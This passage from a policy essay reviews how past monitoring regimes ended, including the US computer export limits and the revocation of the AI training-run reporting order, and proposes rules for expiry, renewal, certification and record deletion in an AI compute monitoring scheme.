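The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Commercial computers were improving at a similar pace. The government argued mainly that machines below each new limit were, or soon would be, so widely available that controlling them was hopeless. Computer makers, who were losing sales, agreed.

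In 1998, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), examined the 1996 decision, which relied heavily on a Stanford University study. GAO found that the study lacked evidence that the computers had become uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them for military purposes.

Congress had meanwhile passed a law requiring the president to justify each increase in a report covering the computers' availability abroad, their military uses and the effect on national security. But in 2002, after the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO again concluded that the government's analysis was not thorough enough. The president had to wait after sending Congress the report, but nobody had to approve it before the new limit took effect.

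GAO had raised a more basic objection in December 2000, calling the control system ineffective. Buyers could match the performance of a controlled computer by linking several slower ones, each below the limit. In effect, the controls were ending because they no longer worked. That can be a good reason to relax controls, but the government had not established what danger remained or what should replace them.

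The relaxation did not last either. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised those controls several times since.

### One signature in January 2025

The US duty to report large training runs ended more abruptly, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The revoking order cancelled dozens of his predecessor's decisions and contained no finding about the danger of AI models. Three days later, the administration said in another order that it wanted to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

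The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required developers to report every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule. If the rule had been final, the new administration would probably have had to follow the procedure for rescinding a regulation and justify its decision. It did not have to do so because the reporting duty rested on an executive order.

The change of president explains the timing of the revocation much better than any evidence does. No evaluation had shown that training runs above 10^26 operations were harmless, and the models trained since have become more dangerous. Supporters of the revocation could reply that nobody had shown the reports to be useful, and that President Biden had also imposed them by signing an order, before any model had demonstrated a severe capability. That is a fair point about the order's origins, and a measure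 introduced without evidence is easier to revoke on the same basis.

One federal duty on developers ended, but California passed its own law later that year, and New York and Illinois followed.

### Exit rules worth copying

The French and Danish orders have continued because officials could always show some threat. The export limits rose mainly because the market had changed, and Executive Order 14110 was revoked after a change of government. No authority in these cases ended monitoring because it had found that the danger had passed. The sample is small and mostly concerns terrorism, which never disappears completely. Software flaws may be different, since people can fix them and test the fix.

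Automatic expiry is still worth having, and it has worked where the danger clearly declined. The EU's rules on digital COVID certificates were due to lapse in June 2022, and legislators extended them once, for a year, before letting them expire. The Danish law that the government knew to be unlawful had no expiry date and stayed in force for five more years. An expiry date at least means that somebody has to sign a renewal, and it lets opponents plan a challenge.

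To be more than a formality, each renewal needs fresh evidence about the danger that justified the original order. The French judges were right that the danger need not be a new one, because a government shouldn't have to end a useful measure merely because the threat has stayed the same. The trouble comes from letting it choose from an open list. Suppose an order can rest on any of four unrelated threats, each of which has a 50% chance of fading within the year. The chance that all four fade is

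0.5^4 ≈ 6%

With only one named threat, the order has a 50% chance of ending. A renewal should therefore concern the same capability as the original finding. If monitoring began because models could break into hospital networks, the authority shouldn't be able to renew it by pointing to biological weapons. It can start a new case for those weapons, using the quick-start rule if urgent.

The specimen rule requires new evidence for each 12-month extension, but it allows any number of extensions. A legislature could add a limit, for example by requiring its own vote after the third extension. A vote is a weak check when the public is frightened, but it makes politicians accountable for a measure that was supposed to be exceptional.

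The cases also support having an outside certifier decide before a renewal takes effect. French judges reviewed the threat carefully, but only when the order was two-thirds over, and Danish judges may never review it. The law could require the certifier to publish its finding 30 days before the expiry date, with access to classified evidence where necessary. If the certifier publishes nothing, monitoring should lapse. The American export reports suggest that making the government explain itself isn't enough, so somebody also needs the power to reject a poor explanation.

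That power should also cover early relaxation. An agency that wants to end level 2 before the expiry date should need a finding that one of the accepted grounds exists, such as a mistaken test or better defences. A later legislature can always repeal the whole scheme, and should be able to. But a single official can't revoke a scheme based on a statute by signing an order, and an expiry date keeps a scheme that is this hard to revoke from becoming permanent.

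The deadline for deleting records could depend on why monitoring ends. If the original finding was mistaken, companies should delete the extra records at once, because there was never a good reason to keep them. If defences have improved, deletion could wait perhaps 90 days in case the improvement was misjudged. The specimen rule lets records be kept until they are 12 months old, which copies the weakest part of the French law. A court could preserve particular records needed for an open investigation or for a company's lawsuit claiming that the authority wrongly monitored it.

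Equipment needs its own deadline for disconnection, and an inspector to confirm that operators have disconnected it. The lower level must also be ready to take over. Moving from level 2 to level 1 is easy because the register keeps running. Moving from raw job records to yes-or-no answers would be much harder. If nobody has built the replacement by the expiry date, officials will face the choice Denmark faced in 2022, between the more intrusive system and none.
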